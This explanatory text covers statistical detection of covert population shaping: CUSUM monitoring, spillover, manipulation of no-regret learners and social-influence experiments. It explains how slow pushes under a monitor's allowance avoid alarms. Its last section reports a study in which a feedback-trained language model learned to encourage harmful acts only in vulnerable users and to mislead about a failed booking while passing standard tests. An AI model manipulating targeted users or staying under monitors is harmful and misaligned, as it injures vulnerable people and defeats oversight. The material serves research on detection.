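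Cumulative-sum monitoring, or CUSUM, raises an alarm during the process instead of waiting for the end. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page. If x is the change measured at the current step and m the change expected without a push, the monitor updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + x − m − k)

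A CUSUM test raises an alarm when its running total exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k keeps ordinary noise from building up in the total, and is usually set to half the smallest push the investigator wants to catch quickly.

For the pooled group with shared noise of 0.02 and a push of 0.01, m is 0 and k is 0.005. If the noise is normally distributed and h is 0.1, the monitor takes about 17 steps on average to detect the push, and when there is no push it gives a false alarm about every 140 steps. Raising h to 0.16 increases the average time between false alarms to about 740 steps, but it also increases the average detection time to about 29 steps.

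*KAISEN* (2026) measured the same tradeoff in a monitor that checks whether a clinical risk model treats groups of patients equally. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms to less than a fifth, but the monitor caught 38 of 48 artificial shifts instead of 41, and the average detection delay rose from roughly 1,800 patients to 3,400.

After an alarm, the investigator has to reset the total to its initial value, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes. The investigator should not reset m at the same time, because m would then include the push, and the monitor would treat the push as normal from then on.

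The allowance also lets a shaper avoid detection by pushing slowly. The monitor in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) accepts a gap of 0.1 between groups plus an allowance of 0.01, so a constant gap of 0.105 would never trigger an alarm. In the pooled example, a push of 0.004 per step is smaller than the allowance of 0.005, so the monitor would raise only false alarms while the push moved people by 4 over 1,000 steps.

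An investigator can catch such a push by keeping a second total with no allowance, starting from a baseline fixed in advance. With noise of 0.02, the push of 0.004 reaches a ratio of 2 after 100 steps. Someone who checks this total at every step needs a higher threshold, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. Collina and colleagues designed a test for learners that uses such a threshold, and any steady push eventually crosses it, however small.

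## Shaping that appears only across a population

A long-term holdout allows time for small effects to accumulate, but the people in it still read, hear and imitate everyone else, so if everyone else has changed, they change too. This effect of the treatment on the comparison group is called a spillover, and it can hide a large shift in the population.

### When the comparison group moves too

Suppose everyone on a platform has an opinion of 0.5, and a week of altered recommendations moves a randomly chosen half of them to 0.7. Each week after that, everyone moves 20% of the way towards the platform's average opinion. The average stays at 0.6, but the gap between the two halves shrinks by 20% every week.

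| Weeks later | Treated half | Untreated half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.633 | 0.567 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 0.611 | 0.589 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 0.601 | 0.599 | 0.002 |

After 20 weeks, an investigator would find almost no difference between the two halves. Yet the recommendations moved the average by 0.1, and would have moved it by 0.2 if everyone had received them. Both halves have clearly moved from where they started, but natural drift could have caused that.

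A longer test doesn't solve the problem. If the platform pushes the treated half by 0.01 every week, the difference between the halves levels off at 0.04, while the average across both halves rises by 0.26 in a year. Spillover can also make the difference overstate the effect, if untreated people react against what treated people post and the two groups move apart.

Participants in the experiments on X and Facebook were a tiny share of all users, so both groups read posts by people whom the platform's ranking had already influenced. The experiments therefore estimate the effect of changing one person's feed, which may be quite different from the effect of changing everyone's.

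### Several learners facing one agent

In a two-player game, a learner with no swap regret keeps an agent from gaining by varying its play. Collina and colleagues show that an agent can sometimes gain this way when it faces several such learners.

In the example, one agent and two learners each choose 0 or 1 in every round. A learner earns 1 if it matches the agent, and the agent earns 1 if the learners' choices differ. Both learners run the same standard no-swap-regret algorithm and see the same moves by the agent, so they always play 1 with the same probability p, but they draw their actions independently. Their choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 when p = 1/2.

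If the agent alternates between 0 and 1, neither action is ever more than one round ahead, so the learners' probabilities stay close to 1/2 and the agent earns almost 1/2 per round. Tossing a fair coin every round works less well. After T tosses, one side typically leads by about √T, and the learning rate in this example is 1/√T, so luck alone moves p a noticeable distance from 1/2. Both learners then lean the same way and agree more often. A biased coin makes them agree even more often.

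Collina and colleagues prove that in a long game the alternating agent gains at least six millionths of a point per round over any fixed mixed action. Their proof uses loose bounds, and a rough calculation for the fair coin gives a gain of about 0.015 points per round. The gain per round is still small, but it doesn't shrink as the game gets longer.

The agent's influence appears only in how often the learners differ from one another. Under either policy, each learner plays 0 and 1 about equally often and earns about half a point per round, so an investigator who examined the learners one at a time would miss the influence.

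Collina and colleagues therefore define protection for the whole group. A set of learning algorithms is jointly non-manipulable if, whatever the agent's payoffs,

best average payoff from a changing strategy ≤ best average payoff from a fixed mixed action + o(1)

where the agent faces those same algorithms on both sides and the o(1) term shrinks to zero as the game gets longer.

#### Why the Stackelberg value no longer works

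With several learners, the Stackelberg value V depends on how the learners respond to each other as well as to the agent. They are usually assumed to play a Nash equilibrium among themselves. In the example above, a fair coin leaves both learners indifferent between 0 and 1, so it is an equilibrium for one always to play 0 and the other always to play 1. If ties go in the agent's favour, V is therefore 1. The alternating agent earns only half of that, so a comparison with V would miss the manipulation, even though the agent does better than any fixed action would against these learners.

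The agent may not even be able to reach V. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which one learner chooses Top or Bottom, the other chooses Left or Right, and the agent has only one action. The payoffs below list the learners first and the agent last.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0, −1 | 1, 1, 0 |

The agent earns 0 in every Nash equilibrium between the learners. But the learners can cycle forever through Top–Left, Bottom–Right and Bottom–Left, in which case the agent loses an average of a third of a point per round. Neither learner has swap regret. For instance, when the row learner plays Bottom, the column learner plays Left and Right equally often, so switching to Top would not raise the row learner's average payoff.

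D'Andrea replaces the Nash equilibrium with a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by swapping one of its actions for another. The correlated Stackelberg value is the most the agent can secure with a fixed mixed action if the learners settle on the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the agent. In this game, the value is −1/3. D'Andrea proves that an agent can always get arbitrarily close to this value against learners that have no swap regret.

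This value is a floor for the agent's payoff, so earning more is not evidence of shaping. An agent that earned 0 in this game would be a third of a point above the floor without making any choices. To test for joint manipulation, an investigator has to rerun all the learners together against the best fixed action, as the definition by Collina and colleagues requires.

#### What joint protection costs

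Collina and colleagues also construct algorithms that give each learner no swap regret and make the group jointly non-manipulable. The learners steer their average play towards a target set. This set consists of outcomes in which the agent uses one mixed action and the learners respond with a Nash equilibrium, plus all mixtures of those outcomes. The learners track the cumulative gap between actual play and points in the set.

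In each round, every learner computes a Nash equilibrium of an imaginary game and plays its own equilibrium strategy. The learners have their real payoffs in this game, but the imaginary agent is rewarded for widening the gap in the direction the gap already points. Since the imaginary agent is making its best move, no move by the real agent can push the gap further in that direction than the imaginary agent's move would. After T rounds, average play is within √(2/T) of the target set, or within 0.01 after 20,000 rounds.

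The learners don't need a shared secret or communication during play, because they all do the same calculation from the agent's public moves. But they have to agree on the method beforehand, and finding a Nash equilibrium every round can take a very long time in large games.

Collina and colleagues prove that no efficient method can avoid this problem in every game, unless an efficient randomised algorithm can find Nash equilibria, which most computer scientists doubt. They take an arbitrary game between two learners and add an agent. All but one of the agent's moves give it a payoff equal to what one of the learners would gain by switching to a particular action. The remaining move always gives it zero. The agent can get a positive payoff whenever the learners are away from equilibrium, but no fixed policy can do so once they reach one. Learners that keep the agent's average payoff close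 to zero must therefore come close to an equilibrium, so running them would be a way to find one.

Sellers on a marketplace are unlikely to coordinate like this, and Collina and colleagues note that regulation often restricts what competitors may share. An investigator shouldn't assume a group is safe from manipulation just because each member's regret is low.

### Assigning whole groups

Cluster randomisation reduces spillover by giving everyone in a town, school or circle of friends the same treatment. In the opinion example, suppose people get 90% of what they see from their own group and 10% from the platform at large. If everyone in half of the groups gets the altered recommendations, the difference is still 0.16 after ten weeks, compared with 0.02 when individuals are assigned separately. It falls to 0.07 after a year, because the effects of even a little contact between groups accumulate.

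Members of a group tend to resemble each other, so each additional member provides less new information. If a group has m members and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the estimate is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 200 groups of 100 people and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 5.95. The 20,000 participants therefore provide about as much information as 3,400 individually assigned people would without spillover.

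An investigator can also measure the spillover by treating half the people in some groups and nobody in others. If the groups are completely separate, untreated people in the half-treated groups will have an average opinion of 0.589 after ten weeks, and people in the untreated groups will still be at 0.5. The difference of 0.089 is the spillover that the comparison within groups missed.

### Parallel worlds

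Completely separate groups can still reach different outcomes by chance. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts measured how large these differences can be. Their experiments, known as Music Lab, let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked.

Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly placed each of the others in one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads. The worlds could therefore differ only through chance and people's influence on one another.

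Salganik and colleagues measured how much each song's share of downloads differed between pairs of worlds. They compared this with the difference between two random halves of the people who had chosen independently, repeating the split 1,000 times. The worlds differed more than the random halves did, and they differed even more in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads. The songs that were most popular among independent listeners rarely did badly and the least popular rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

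Someone who saw only one of these worlds couldn't tell whether a song had reached the top because of its quality, a lucky start or a person who had inflated its early count. A single history doesn't show the range of histories that natural drift can produce in a population like this.

A larger population may help very little, as an extreme example shows. Suppose two songs start with one download each, and each newcomer chooses between them with probabilities equal to their current shares. The shares eventually settle, but a song's final share is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Observing a million listeners would reveal the final share in this world very precisely, but wouldn't help predict it in another. If a shaper raised one song's final share by 0.1 on average, an investigator would need about 130 worlds with the shaper and 130 without to have an 80% chance of detecting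 the effect. Comparing two groups in the same world cancels out the effects of news they share, but chance differences between separate worlds remain.

#### Reversing the parties

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) used the same design for political opinions. They asked US Democrats and Republicans about 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of the ten worlds, participants could see which party had been more likely to agree so far.

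On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to agree in some worlds and less likely in others. The average gap between the parties was 0.29 among people who identified strongly with their party and 0.21 among the rest, compared with about 0.1 in the two worlds without this information. Macy and colleagues averaged the sizes of the gaps and ignored their direction. If they had kept the direction, opposite gaps would have partly cancelled out and social influence would have seemed weaker.

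They also ran the experiment as a game in which participants could win $100 by predicting which party would agree with each statement. The table shows how well two things predicted the gap between the parties in the worlds with influence.

| | Survey | Prediction game |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,271 | 2,310 |
| Correlation with the first ten answers in the same world | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Correlation with the worlds without influence | 0.18 or 0.43 | 0.69 |

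The paper gives two figures for the survey, both well below 0.67. In the game, many participants predicted the opposite of what earlier participants had suggested, so social influence was weaker and people's own leanings mattered more.

These results suggest that a shaper who supplied the first ten answers in the survey might influence the roughly 220 people who followed. If an investigator hid the party information from some of the later participants, the comparison would show that the information affects opinions, but not who had set the direction of that effect.

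#### When a population corrects itself

Worlds that drift apart may later converge. Macy and colleagues cite a reanalysis by van de Rijt, who found that the Music Lab worlds were converging on the results obtained without social influence. They found no such convergence in their own worlds, and suggest that the displays explain the difference. Music Lab's display showed exact download counts, so every download of an unpopular song slightly improved its chances. Theirs showed only which party was ahead, so a few unusual answers usually left it unchanged.

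Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, found a condition for when an early lead can last. Suppose people choose between two options, one of which is less appealing. When both are equally popular, people choose the more appealing option more often, by a difference in probability of d. As the less appealing option goes from just under half of all choices to just over half, the probability that the next person chooses it jumps by M. If M is greater than d, the less appealing option can keep its majority permanently, which they call lock-in. The probability that this happens is at least

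2(M − d)(1 − d) / [(1 − d)(1 − d + M) + 2M]

Suppose M = 0.2, d = 0.1, and people care only about which option is ahead. They choose the less appealing option 35% of the time when it is behind and 55% when it leads. Its share can therefore settle at either 35% or 55%, and the formula gives at least a 13% chance that it settles at 55%.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues checked the condition against three earlier experiments, including the survey by Macy and colleagues. The less appealing option ended with a majority in at least one world for 28 of the 29 questions where M was greater than d, and for 5 of the 26 where it wasn't. They mostly estimated M from the same data, so the results are better evidence that the condition explains these experiments than that it predicts new ones.

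In one of the three experiments, the researchers deliberately pushed the less appealing option on seven questions, mostly about taste, by giving it a false lead of about 110 answers to 10. After 3,500 real participants had answered, that option had lost its majority on all seven. In Macy and colleagues' survey, the party inherently less likely to support a statement ended up supporting it more than the other party in at least one world on 19 of the 20 issues, without any push.

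An investigator who can estimate how popularity affects choices can work out where a population could settle through natural drift. If it could settle at only one point but stays somewhere else, something other than ordinary social influence is probably holding it there. If it could settle at either of two points, the final result can't show whether a shaper or luck led it there. A shaper may only need to act until its preferred option takes the lead, because people's influence on each other can then maintain the majority. A study that began after the shaper stopped would find no one shaping the population.

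### Language after chatbots spread

A chatbot that most people use could change a whole language community, and there is no copy of that community without chatbots to compare it with. Suppose people start using a word more often after chatbots that favour it become common. Comparing chatbot users with other people could understate the change, because the two groups talk to each other and read the same texts. Chatbots may also have written some of those texts, so recordings of unscripted conversation would be better evidence than writing that people's own language had changed.

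Words that chatbots don't favour, but that have similar meanings and histories to those they do, could stand in for the missing population. But chatbots may also make these words less common, because people use the favoured words instead. Suppose a favoured word and its synonym each appear 10 times per million words, and natural drift would have raised both to 13. If chatbots lead people to replace the synonym with the favoured word 3 times per million, the counts become 16 and 10. The difference of 6 is twice the 3 uses that chatbots added to the favoured word. Words from unrelated subjects avoid this problem, but are less likely to have followed the same trend.

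Changes to the chatbots could provide better evidence. If a new version replaces one favourite word with another, and people later use the first word less and the second more, natural drift is an unlikely explanation. The Spanish words that were gaining accents until the 1881 reform provided similar evidence of the academy's influence. But a chatbot's company might never have noticed the words, so even a clear effect on the language could be unintended.

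### Shaping aimed at a few people

A population average can also hide shaping that affects only a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get positive ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use, theft or violence. Vulnerable users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, while the rest preferred appropriate advice. Background descriptions implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the rest made their own decisions.

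Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to treat everyone else appropriately. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were the same as before training.

A larger test of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. If the model behaved badly in every conversation with a vulnerable user and in no others, a random sample of 100 conversations would miss the problem 13% of the time, and a sample of 500 would almost never miss it. But if a test's questions never suggest that the user is vulnerable, adding more of them might not reveal the problem.

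Williams and colleagues showed the difference using pairs of conversations that were almost identical and differed only in the user's character traits. An investigator who knows which trait matters can compare the two replies directly. Otherwise, they have to test many traits, and testing 50 at the usual 5% level would produce two or three false alarms on average. The trait may also be hard to guess, because the model still learned to target vulnerable users when their descriptions didn't call them gullible.

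The company that trained the model can search its training conversations, but outsiders usually can't. Another language model could recognise open encouragement of harm in these conversations but was less reliable when the manipulation was subtle. In a separate setting, a chatbot helped users book tickets with a tool that failed. Filtering out harmful training examples stopped it from falsely saying the booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

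Trying to make the model safer could also make the problem harder to find. When Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training, the model did better on the tests but still encouraged vulnerable users.

Training produced the targeting, since the model could earn the highest ratings only by treating the two groups differently. It is less clear whether the model planned it. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, but such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer. Each therapy conversation was also a single exchange with a simulated user. The experiment therefore shows that training can teach a model to find people it can influence, but not how much real people would change after months of such conversations.
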